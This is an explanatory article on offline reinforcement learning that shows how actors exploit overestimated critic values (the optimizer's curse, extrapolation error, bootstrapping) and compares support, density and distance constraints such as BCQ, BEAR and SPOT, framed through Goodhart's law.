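# Actor exploitation of critic errors, and support constraints as a guard against Goodhart's law

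## What are actors, critics and support constraints?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a program to make a sequence of decisions, using a numerical reward to measure success. One of its standard designs, the actor-critic method, trains two functions together. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic estimates how well each choice will turn out. Training moves the actor toward the choices that the critic scores highest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the pairing to 1983, when Barto and colleagues used such a system to balance a pole.

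The critic's scores are estimates, and some are too high. Because the actor is trained to choose actions with high scores, it tends to choose the overrated ones. The problem is worse when all the training data come from a fixed record of past behaviour, since nobody then tries the overrated actions and sees them fail. One remedy is a support constraint, which limits the actor to actions that appear often enough in the record. Other methods lower the critic's scores for unfamiliar actions, or train the actor only to copy recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones.

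### The basic terms

A robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf makes two decisions. When the cup is on the table, the arm can grip it from the side or from the top. Once it holds the cup, it can lift slowly or quickly. Each situation is a state, written s, and each option is an action, written a. After every action the arm receives a number called the reward, written r, which here is 1 if the cup ends up on the shelf and 0 otherwise.

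A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less. A reward one step away is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward two steps away by γ². With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for a success one step later adds 0.9 to the return.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions of a policy's two value functions. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s, so it is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each action. The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much its expected return exceeds that average.

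Suppose that, once the cup is in the gripper, a slow lift gets it to the shelf 90% of the time and a quick lift 40% of the time. Q is then 0.9 for the slow lift and 0.4 for the quick one. A policy that lifts slowly four times out of five has V = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The slow lift's advantage is +0.1 and the quick lift's is −0.4. One step earlier, a side grip that always holds earns no immediate reward, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its Q is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

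### How the critic and the actor train

In practice nobody hands the program these success rates. It has records of single steps, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state s'. The critic is usually a neural network, and it trains by regression toward a target built from each record:

r + γQ(s',π(s'))

This is the Bellman target, as defined in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019). Here π(s') is the action the actor would choose in the next state; if the actor chooses at random, the target averages over its choices. Suppose a record reads "side grip, reward 0, cup now in gripper". If the current actor would lift slowly next, and the critic gives the slow lift 0.9, the target for the side grip is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Training then nudges the critic's value for the side grip toward 0.81.

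The target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. This way, the program doesn't have to wait for the end of every attempt. But it also means that only the reward and the next state come from the record. The actor chooses the next action, which the arm may never have taken.

The actor's update is simpler. For states in the record, training adjusts the actor to raise Q(s,π(s)). With a neural network, this means finding the slope of the critic's output with respect to the action and changing the actor's parameters so that its action moves up that slope. The update uses neither the action the arm took in that state nor any measure of how much data supports the critic's value. If the critic gives 0.9 to a slow lift and 0.95 to a wild swing, the actor moves toward the swing.

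When the arm can keep practising, this mistake tends to correct itself. The actor tries the swing, the cup flies across the room, and a new record with reward 0 enters the data. The critic's value for the swing falls, and the actor goes back to lifting. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimation may help in this setting, because it leads the arm to try actions it has little information about.

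Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset with no new interaction, has no such repair. The swing is not in the log, so there is no record to correct the 0.95. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistakes in the critic's values extrapolation error. More passes over the same log do not help, because it does not show what happens after a swing. Bista (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that learning with interaction can be unsafe because the program explores, while learning offline can be unsafe because the program cannot check its extrapolations.

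There are good reasons to accept that handicap. A hospital cannot let a half-trained policy treat patients to find out which treatments fail, but it has years of treatment histories. Robots accumulate logs too. Levine and colleagues describe QT-Opt, a system that learned to grasp objects effectively from camera images using only a log of about 500,000 attempts. Further practice on the robot still improved it considerably, which suggests that new experience supplies something the old data lack.

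### Support, density ratio and two divergences

The policy that produced the dataset is called the behaviour policy, written β. It may be a person, an older program or a mixture of several. Suppose the arm's log holds 1,000 attempts at picking up the cup, 990 with a side grip and 10 with a top grip. Then β gives the side grip a probability of about 0.99 and the top grip about 0.01. These probabilities are estimates from the counts, because β itself is often unknown.

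*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) finds that the usual ways of getting a policy out of a critic share one principle, which is to maximize the values while staying close to β so that the policy doesn't exploit the critic's errors. But "close" has several meanings, and a policy can easily be close to β in one sense and far from it in another.

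The support of β in a state is the set of actions that β takes there with more than zero probability. In practice, the cutoff has to be higher than zero. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) sets a threshold ε and requires that π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) ≤ ε, where π(a|s) is the probability that π takes action a in state s. This is a support constraint. With ε = 0.05, the top grip, which β uses with probability 0.01, is forbidden, and the arm must always grip from the side. With ε = 0.005, both grips are allowed and the constraint doesn't limit how often the actor uses each one, so it may grip from the top once in a thousand attempts or every time.

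The density ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s) does reflect that difference. It is how many times as often the actor takes an action as the behaviour policy did. An actor that uses the top grip 2% of the time has a density ratio of 0.02/0.01 = 2 for that grip, and one that uses it 99% of the time has a ratio of 99. For the side grip, the same two actors have ratios of about 0.99 and 0.01.

A divergence condenses the ratios for all actions in a state into one number, which is zero when the two policies agree. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio over the actor's choices:

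KL = Σ π(a|s) · ln[π(a|s)/β(a|s)]

For the actor that grips from the top 99% of the time, this is 0.99 × ln 99 + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99), or about 4.50. The χ² divergence (chi-squared) instead takes the squared distance of each ratio from 1 and averages it over the behaviour policy's choices:

χ² = Σ β(a|s) · [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]²

For the same actor the top grip alone contributes 0.01 × 98², about 96, and the total is about 97.

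| Policy | Side grip | Top grip | Density ratio, top grip | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly shifted actor | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Reversed actor | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 | 4.50 | 97.0 |

All three policies have the same support, since each uses both grips. A support constraint with ε = 0.005 allows both actors, although one has barely changed the old behaviour and the other has reversed it.

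KL and χ² give the same order, but χ² rises more steeply. Suppose the log had held one top grip in 1,000 attempts instead of ten. The reversed actor's density ratio would rise from 99 to 990. KL would rise only from 4.5 to about 6.8, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio, while χ² would rise from 97 to about 979, roughly in proportion to the ratio itself. A limit on χ² therefore restricts an actor that relies on rare actions much more tightly. Both divergences are infinite if the actor gives any probability to an action that β never takes.

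The support constraint is the laxest of the three, which can be an advantage, as a case from Levine and colleagues shows. If the behaviour policy chooses between the two grips by tossing a coin, the log has ample data on both, and if the top grip is better, the actor should use it every time. That policy has a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, from the coin toss. Any KL limit below that would force the arm to use the worse grip some of the time, even though the critic has plenty of evidence in that state. The support constraint lets the actor always use the better grip. Kumar and colleagues had already objected that keeping the probabilities close to those of a nearly random behaviour policy makes the actor nearly random too, however good the data.

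### Goodhart's law

An actor that exploits its critic's errors is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in Britain, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control the outcome. The law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For the arm, the measure is the critic's score and the goal is the true return.

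*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists four mechanisms that can open this gap. The regressional and extremal mechanisms apply most directly to critics.

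Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If a measure equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the option with the highest measure selects partly for a high goal value and partly for a lucky error. Suppose the arm can grip the cup at twenty different heights, every height truly succeeds 60% of the time, and the log holds five attempts at each. The chance that at least one height shows five successes out of five is about 80%. A critic that averages the records would give that height a value of 1, and the actor would choose it, though its true value is 0.6. When the options differ in quality, selecting by a noisy score still helps on average, but by less than the scores indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

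Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection pushes a system outside the range where the measure was observed to track the goal. Suppose every lift in the log was fairly slow, and the somewhat faster ones did a little better. A critic that extends this trend in a straight line will give its top score to a speed at which the cup leaves the gripper. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of failure as a model that fits well where there are data but omits terms that matter elsewhere. In another kind, the system itself behaves differently outside the observed range. For example, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a correct rule for low altitudes fails higher up. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation,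 and says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

Reward models can be exploited in the same way as critics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model as a function that is trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt and gives a whole response from a language model a single quality score. It scores the finished response and normally stays fixed while the policy trains. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a critic, by contrast, estimates the return still to come under the current policy and keeps changing with it. Both are learned evaluators, meaning trained models whose scores something else optimizes.

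A support constraint seems well suited to the extremal variant, since it rules out actions for which the evaluator has no data. Its effect on the regressional variant is less obvious. The reversed actor in the table satisfies the constraint, yet 99% of its decisions rest on ten recorded attempts. This leaves open whether keeping the actor near the data limits the damage a flawed evaluator can do.

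## Why does an actor seek out its critic's errors?

An actor seeks out its critic's errors partly because of regressional Goodhart. An actor that follows a noisy score selects partly for actions the critic overrates, even when the critic is right on average. The problem is worse where there is little data, and worse still when the critic learns from its own estimates.

### Choosing the highest estimate

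Suppose ten actions are available in a state, each with a true value of 0. The critic's estimate for each action has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is above 0 unless all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. On average, the highest estimate is about 1.54 too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which is about business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. On average, that project is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The gap averages 0.56 standard deviations with two equally good projects, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

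Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that, for options of any quality, the estimate for the option that looks best is on average at least as high as its true value. Compared with the option that is truly best, the option that looks best has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option. That difference averages zero for the truly best option, because its estimate is unbiased, so it averages zero or more for the option that looks best.

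The curse weakens when the options differ clearly. In a correction to their own figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) took three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time. When the values lie two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the analyst picks correctly 92% of the time. Errors shared by all the options also do less harm. If an oil company overestimates the size of a field, all its plans for drilling there look better by similar amounts, so their ranking changes little.

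The curse may do no harm in a single decision. All ten actions in the example are worth 0, so the actor loses nothing by taking the one the critic overestimates most. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the decision can be perfectly sensible even though its estimated value is too high. A critic, however, then uses that estimate as a training target.

Reinforcement learning researchers had met the problem years before it had this name. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learning, a method with no separate actor. Its target simply takes the highest value in the next state:

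r + γ max Q(s',a')

They assumed n equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The target is then too high by γε(n−1)/(n+1) on average, or about 0.82γε for ten actions. They expected a bias of nearly this size in navigation, where many moves lead to about equally good places, and a smaller one in games, where few moves are good.

As a remedy, *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposes splitting the experience between two critics. One critic picks the action and the other supplies its value. In the ten-action example, the second critic's errors are independent of the choice, so its value for the chosen action averages 0 instead of 1.54. When the actions differ in quality, the method can underestimate the best action's value, because the first critic sometimes picks an inferior action and the target then contains that action's lower value.

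The bias doesn't require errors to be random or independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered m equally good actions whose value estimates have errors that sum to zero and a mean squared error of C. They proved that the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is at least a third. They also tested DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep neural network, on Atari video games. Its final value estimates were higher than the returns it achieved, and in some games they were far higher. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN, which applies the two-critic idea, gave more accurate values and much higher scores on several games.

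*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that overestimation also affects an actor trained by small gradient steps, even though it never computes a maximum over all actions. The proof compares two small updates of the same actor. One follows the slope of the critic, and the other follows the slope of the true value function, which is unknown in practice. The critic gives the first updated actor a higher score, but the second has a higher true value. If the critic does not underrate the second actor on average, it must overrate the first or, at best, rate it correctly.

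They then measured the effect in DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on two simulated walking robots. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 actual runs, and the estimate was clearly too high. They also describe a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor's next update makes that action more likely, and the overestimate grows over many updates.

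### Errors where the data run out

So far every action has had errors of the same typical size. In a fixed dataset, the errors are usually largest for actions missing from the data, and selection can then lead the actor to a worse action as well as inflate its estimated value. Suppose one action has so much data that the critic correctly values it at 0. Ten others never appear in the data and are truly worth −1, and the critic's errors for them have a standard deviation of 1. Each of the ten has a 16% chance of scoring above 0. The chance that at least one does is about 82%, so in most states like this one the actor chooses an action worth −1 over one worth 0.

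In their 2019 paper on extrapolation error, Fujimoto and colleagues list three causes of such errors:

- **Absent data.** If the log holds nothing similar to the actor's next action, the critic's value for it can be arbitrarily wrong. The wild swing of the robot arm is a case of this.
- **Model bias.** When outcomes are partly random, a small sample misstates their odds. A quick lift gets the cup to the shelf 40% of the time, but if the log holds only two quick lifts, there is a 16% chance that both succeeded. The critic would then learn a value of 1.
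- **Training mismatch.** Training draws records evenly from the log, so it fits common actions best. With 990 side grips and 10 top grips, 99% of the training examples for that state concern the side grip. An actor that always grips from the top then depends on a value that received 1% of the training.

Giving more weight to the records that resemble the current actor's choices can help correct the training mismatch, but only for actions that have records.

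Extrapolation error may lead the critic to underrate unfamiliar actions as often as it overrates them. Because the actor maximizes the critic's estimates, it passes over the underrated actions and moves toward the overrated ones. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this maximization turns two-sided errors into a persistent overestimate.

Training a critic on exact values does not prevent overestimation either. Van Hasselt and colleagues built a small example with ten actions that all have the same true value in each state. They fitted one curve per action to exact values, leaving out different states for different actions. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. Curves flexible enough to pass through every sample, as deep networks are, made the overestimation worse because they were further from the true values between samples.

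### How bootstrapping enlarges the errors

A selection bias of 0.1 sounds harmless in a task whose returns run to 100. But with bootstrapping, the bias enters again at every step. Suppose that choosing the next action always adds a bias of δ. In the first round of training, each target is too high by γδ. In the second round, the next state's value already carries that error and the choice adds another δ, so the target is too high by γ(γδ + δ) = γδ + γ²δ. Continued without end, the sum is

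γδ + γ²δ + γ³δ + … = γδ/(1−γ)

With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the error is 0.099 after one round, about 0.95 after ten, about 6.3 after a hundred, and 9.9 in the limit. With γ = 0.9, the limit is only 0.9. The formula assumes the same bias at every choice and a task that never ends. The cup task has two decisions, so the bias enters a single target and cannot build up. A robot that must walk for a thousand steps comes much closer to meeting the formula's assumptions.

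Kumar and colleagues give a general bound in which the critic's total error for an action is at most the new error from the current round of fitting plus γ times the largest error among the actions available next. Training never directly reduces the errors at out-of-distribution actions, so an actor that chooses such actions keeps adding large errors to this bound. The critic's values for familiar actions then become inaccurate too, because their targets depend on what the actor would do next.

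Thrun and Schwartz saw the result in 1993. Their simulated robot had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal and received a reward of 1 for arriving, so no true value could exceed 1. With one of the function approximators they tried, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more. Even their best approximator failed completely once the discount factor reached 0.98.

Overestimation does harm because it differs from state to state, which can change the ranking of the actions. If it raised all values equally, the ranking would stay the same. On a long path to a distant goal, neighbouring states differ only slightly in value, so a modest error can make a step away from the goal look better than a step toward it. Thrun and Schwartz calculated how accurate the value function has to be in their worst-case setting. For a 60-step path with five actions per state, they expect Q-learning to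 fail once ε exceeds about 0.009, whatever the discount factor.

### The experiments on fixed data

Fujimoto and colleagues (2019) gave the clearest early demonstration that this matters offline. They trained DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In each of three experiments, a behavioural agent acted and produced the data, and an off-policy agent learned from those data without ever acting.

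| Experiment | Where the data came from | What happened to the off-policy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything a learning agent did in 1 million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions | It did worse than the behavioural agent, with highly unstable values |
| Concurrent | A learning agent with a little noise; both agents trained on the same data at the same time | It did worse in every trial, and its values diverged while the behavioural agent's stayed stable |
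| Imitation | 1 million steps by a trained expert | It soon chose non-expert actions, its values diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn |

The final buffer was large and varied, so a lack of variety is not the whole explanation. An expert's log contains few bad actions, so it gives the critic little evidence that other actions are bad. This can explain why good examples did not help in the imitation experiment.

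The concurrent experiment is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only the behavioural agent learned to hop. The data were therefore good enough for that algorithm. The difference was that only the behavioural agent tried out its own preferred actions.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure when they trained SAC, another actor-critic method, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The critic's value estimates became huge and positive while the actual returns were negative. Enlarging the dataset did not fix the problem, although more data normally cures overfitting. More expert data mostly adds records of the same expert actions.

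Online training is less prone to this failure because the actor tries the overrated actions and the results correct the critic, as with the robot arm's wild swing. These corrections often keep learning from failing, but they don't remove all of the critic's errors. DQN still overestimated action values even though it played the Atari games throughout its training.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of this correction an agent needs. They repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games, with an active agent that played and a passive one that learned only from the active agent's play. The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately. When 10–20% of the second agent's training data came from its own play, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

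In the same study, Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, but that the cause is a network extrapolating badly from data with too few examples of alternative actions. When they gave the passive agent the active agent's training targets in place of its own, the overestimation vanished, but the passive agent still played badly in all but the easiest games. In another test, they copied a trained agent, kept the original playing without further training, and trained the copy to predict the returns that followed the original's actions, without bootstrapping. The copy's play collapsed too. The passive agent's values showed strong, growing overestimation in only about 12 of the 57 games. An agent can fail without such large errors, because it will choose a poor action that scores even slightly above a good one.

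Kumar and colleagues had named bootstrapping from out-of-distribution actions as a key source of instability. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns diverging values and the other poor play. The settings also differ, because an Atari agent chooses from a short list of buttons, while HalfCheetah's actor can search a continuous range of joint movements for one that the critic overrates. Still, a method that only keeps the critic's values from diverging may leave the ranking of actions wrong.

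### What recent work still finds

These experiments are several years old and used plain online algorithms with no protection against extrapolation error. Offline methods have since added many safeguards, but *SMAC* (2026) still calls value estimation errors the main problem that these methods try to overcome. Like the 2019 papers, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes overestimation to value errors on unfamiliar next actions, which accumulate through the targets.

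Larger networks have not stopped errors from accumulating through bootstrapping. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compares standard one-step targets with targets that add up several recorded rewards before they bootstrap. The one-step critics had large errors relative to the true values, even though the datasets covered the actions uniformly. Bigger models and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Bootstrapping can therefore amplify errors even when the data cover the actions well.

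The safeguards are hard to set. In *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain that extrapolation errors and overestimation return if the pull toward the data is too weak, but the actor does little more than copy the logged actions if it is too strong. They also warn that on mixed datasets, adjusting the constraint only in states from the most successful runs may cause "catastrophic overestimation" in other states.

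*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured the actor's drift directly. The researchers started three actors from the same initial network. One only copied the data, another copied the data with weights from a critic, and a third maximized the critic's value with a penalty for leaving the data. The researchers marked out a region meant to contain 95% of the unweighted copier's actions. After training, 6.8% of the unweighted copier's actions fell outside this region, compared with 31.3% for the weighted copier and 16.8% for the maximizer.

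Drift alone might be harmless, because some unusual actions really are better, and these percentages don't measure how the actions outside the region would have turned out. But the critics scored those actions higher than the ones inside, so both critic-trained actors had moved toward actions that the critic favoured and the data supported less.

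## How do explicit constraints keep actions near the data?

The most direct way to stop an actor from choosing unfamiliar actions is to remove them from its options. Fujimoto and colleagues did this in 2019 with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which they designed after seeing ordinary actor-critic training fail on Hopper. They began with small problems, where the critic is a table with one value for each state and action, then adapted the idea to neural networks.

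### Learning only from recorded actions

The target in ordinary Q-learning takes the highest value among all actions in the next state. The batch-constrained target takes the highest value among the actions that the dataset contains for that state:

r + γ max Q(s',a'), where (s',a') is in the dataset

Training never updates the table entry for an action missing from the data, so the entry keeps its arbitrary starting value. Ordinary Q-learning may copy that value into its targets, whereas the batch-constrained rule never uses such entries.

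The rule can still find a policy better than anything in the log. Suppose the cup task is deterministic and the log holds two attempts. In one, the arm grips the cup from the side, lifts quickly and drops it. In the other, a person puts the cup in the gripper, and the arm lifts slowly and succeeds. No attempt that started from the table succeeded, but both passed through the state "cup in gripper". The rule gives the slow lift a value of 1 in that state, so with γ = 0.9 the side grip gets 0.9. The resulting policy grips from the side and lifts slowly.

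Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this works whenever two conditions hold. The environment must be deterministic, meaning each action in a given state always has the same outcome. The dataset must also be coherent, meaning every state an action leads to appears as the start of another record, unless the task ends there. A log of complete attempts is coherent. With enough training, the rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any state in the dataset, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

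In a deterministic environment, one record of an action is enough to learn its outcome. When outcomes are random, a lemma in the same paper shows that a policy's values are exact for every possible reward only if the outcome frequencies in the dataset equal the true probabilities for every action the policy uses, which may take unlimited data. For a quick lift that succeeds 40% of the time, the estimated success rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points after a hundred recorded lifts, and by about half a point after ten thousand. The batch-constrained rule gives no protection against two lucky quick lifts, because the quick lift is in the dataset.

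### The version with neural networks

A robot's joints move through a continuous range, so a log almost never contains the same state twice, and a rule about exact matches would leave nearly no choice. BCQ therefore allows actions that resemble what the behaviour policy would do in the current state. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. A generative model, which has learned to imitate the recorded actions, produces n candidates for the current state. Fujimoto and colleagues use n = 10.
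2. Another network shifts each candidate by at most Φ in either direction. It trains to make the shifts that raise the critic's score.
3. The critic scores the shifted candidates, and the actor takes the highest.

The generative model is a variational autoencoder, or VAE. It learns to compress each recorded action into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the action from them. It produces new actions by applying the same rebuilding step to random numbers. BCQ keeps these numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 so that the new actions stay close to typical ones.

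The training targets use the same candidates but two critics. Each candidate's value is 0.75 times the lower estimate plus 0.25 times the higher one. Suppose the critics give one candidate 0.9 and 0.5, and another 0.7 and 0.65. The first has the higher average, but its weighted value is only 0.60, while the second's is 0.66. Critics tend to disagree where data are scarce, so this weighting steers the policy toward states that the log covers well.

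The settings n and Φ determine how much the critic can influence the choice of action. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the actor takes whatever action the generative model produces, which is behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded actions. As n grows without limit and Φ covers the whole range of actions, BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning. With Φ = 0, picking the best of n candidates can make an action at most n times as likely as under the generative model. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised Φ on expert data, returns fell and the critic's values became less stable.

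The BCQ experiments used the three kinds of data on which the unprotected agent had failed, plus a fourth in which an expert acted at random 30% of the time and with a lot of noise otherwise. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on all four. Behaviour cloning did better than BCQ on the pure expert data, where a critic could add little.

Fujimoto and colleagues also tested agreement among critics as a substitute for a generative model of the data. They trained four or ten critics on expert data and had the actor choose the actions on which the critics disagreed least. This stabilized the values, but the actor still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ.

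### BEAR and the limit on support

Kumar and colleagues thought BCQ stayed too close to the behaviour policy, β. An action that β takes 1% of the time has less than a 10% chance of appearing among ten candidates, however highly the critic scores it. Their objection to imitating a nearly random behaviour policy also applied to BCQ. Their method, BEAR, aims to impose only a support constraint with threshold ε.

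They justify this with a bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best possible one. Leaving aside a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

γCδ/(1−γ)² + α/(1−γ)

Here δ is the critic's fitting error on permitted actions. The concentrability coefficient C measures how much more often permitted policies could visit some states than those states appear in the data. It is 1 if β is the only permitted policy, and it can be infinite if a permitted policy reaches states absent from the data. The suboptimality constant α is the largest loss that excluding the other actions can cause in one step. A higher ε lowers C but raises α.

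A small grid world shows the trade-off between limiting critic errors and finding a good policy. The goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the behaviour policy mostly walks to the bottom-right and only occasionally goes elsewhere. Without a constraint, large errors spread from rarely visited squares to well-covered ones. A critic that evaluates only the behaviour policy avoids most of these errors, but it learns the values of a policy that mostly goes to the wrong corner. With a moderate support constraint, the errors stay mostly in the rarely visited squares, and the learned values can still lead to the goal.

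The bound is too loose to certify a trained policy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 100, but a fitting error of 0.01 makes the bound's first term 99 even in the best case of C = 1. Kumar and colleagues also prove that a support constraint keeps C finite, but their limit on C grows as the rarest reachable state becomes rarer in the data. With ε = 0.05, a permitted policy can take three 5% actions in a row and reach a state that β reaches this way once in 8,000 attempts.

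BEAR can't apply the threshold directly because β is unknown. Instead, it compares a few of the actor's actions with a few from a fitted model of β, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD is small when actions from the two sources resemble each other as much as actions from the same source do. With many samples, it would detect any difference in probabilities, but with only four or five, it mostly detects actions outside β's range. In simulations with small samples, MMD was slightly lower between a bell curve and a flat distribution over the same range than between two sets of samples from the same bell curve. BEAR therefore uses small samples and keeps the average MMD below 0.05 while the actor maximizes the critic's score.

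Kumar and colleagues then trained on a million recorded steps from behaviour policies of three different qualities:

| Behaviour policy | BEAR | BCQ | Unprotected actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Beat the average return in the data | Did poorly | Often did well |
| Partly trained | Clearly beat both other methods | Stayed close to behaviour cloning | Did much worse than BEAR |
| Near-optimal | Matched the data | Did well | Failed |

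The unprotected method's success on random data fits their explanation, because a random policy tries every action and so leaves hardly any out-of-distribution. Replacing MMD with a KL limit worsened results on data from partly trained policies for Hopper and for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, even after careful tuning. On HalfCheetah, the KL version sometimes learned faster.

Later experiments did not reproduce BEAR's lead. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Over 15 datasets of simulated running and hopping, BCQ totals 968.0 and BEAR 581.7. On Walker2d data from a partly trained policy, BEAR scores −0.2, no better than a random policy.

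A likely reason is that BEAR enforced only a loose limit, which *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found in an earlier comparison by estimating how probable each method's actions were under the behaviour policy. The poor scores are therefore evidence against MMD as a measure of support, and much weaker evidence against the support constraint itself.

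### Penalties in the actor's training

Other methods let the actor choose any action but penalise unusual ones during training. TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu proposed in 2021, is the simplest. It adds a behaviour-cloning term to TD3, an actor-critic method that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets. Training then rewards the actor for a high critic score and penalises it for the squared distance between its action and the recorded one. The method needs no model of β.

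A squared-distance penalty can favor a bad action when the data contain several good but different actions. Suppose half the recorded movements go left around an obstacle and half go right. The action with the smallest average squared distance goes straight into the obstacle, which none of the recorded movements did. The actor avoids this only if the critic's value estimates outweigh the penalty.

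SPOT, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, penalizes low probability under β instead of distance. A VAE first learns to estimate β(a|s), and the actor then maximizes

Q(s,π(s)) + λ log β(π(s)|s)

where λ sets the strength of the constraint. Wu and colleagues derive this from a support constraint that holds in every state. Because that would mean an unmanageable number of constraints, they replace it with a limit on the average of log β over all states in the dataset. An average allows exceptions, so the actor can take a very unlikely action in a few states if it behaves conventionally elsewhere.

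The formula also favours common actions over rare ones when both are inside the support. In the grip example, β uses the side grip 99% of the time and the top grip 1% of the time. The actor would switch to the top grip only if the critic valued it above the side grip by at least λ ln 99, or about 4.6λ. A true support constraint with ε = 0.005 would let the actor switch for any advantage.

*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests SPOT in a grid where the agent can move only right or down and one path leads to the goal. The behaviour policy takes the correct step less often as the goal gets nearer. SPOT chose well where the correct step was common but failed where it was rare. The paper's method, OSC, replaces SPOT's log β term with one that is constant inside the support and drops steeply at its edge, so the actor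 is penalised for leaving the support but not for choosing a rare action within it.

### What each constraint can miss

Mao and colleagues sort offline methods into four groups by what their constraint compares:

| Constraint | What it limits | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | The difference between the actor's probabilities and β's | TD3+BC | A poor behaviour policy holds the actor back |
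| Support | Use of actions that β rarely or never takes | BCQ, BEAR, SPOT | It needs an accurate model of β |
| Sample | Use of any action not in the dataset | Methods that copy recorded actions with weights | It cannot find a better action near a recorded one |
| Neighbourhood | Distance from the nearest recorded action | ANQ | The radius has to suit the data |

The methods are grouped by what they aim for, which can differ from how they behave. Mao and colleagues class SPOT as a support constraint, although its penalty depends on how common an action is. BCQ with few candidates also stays closer to β's probabilities than a pure support constraint would require.

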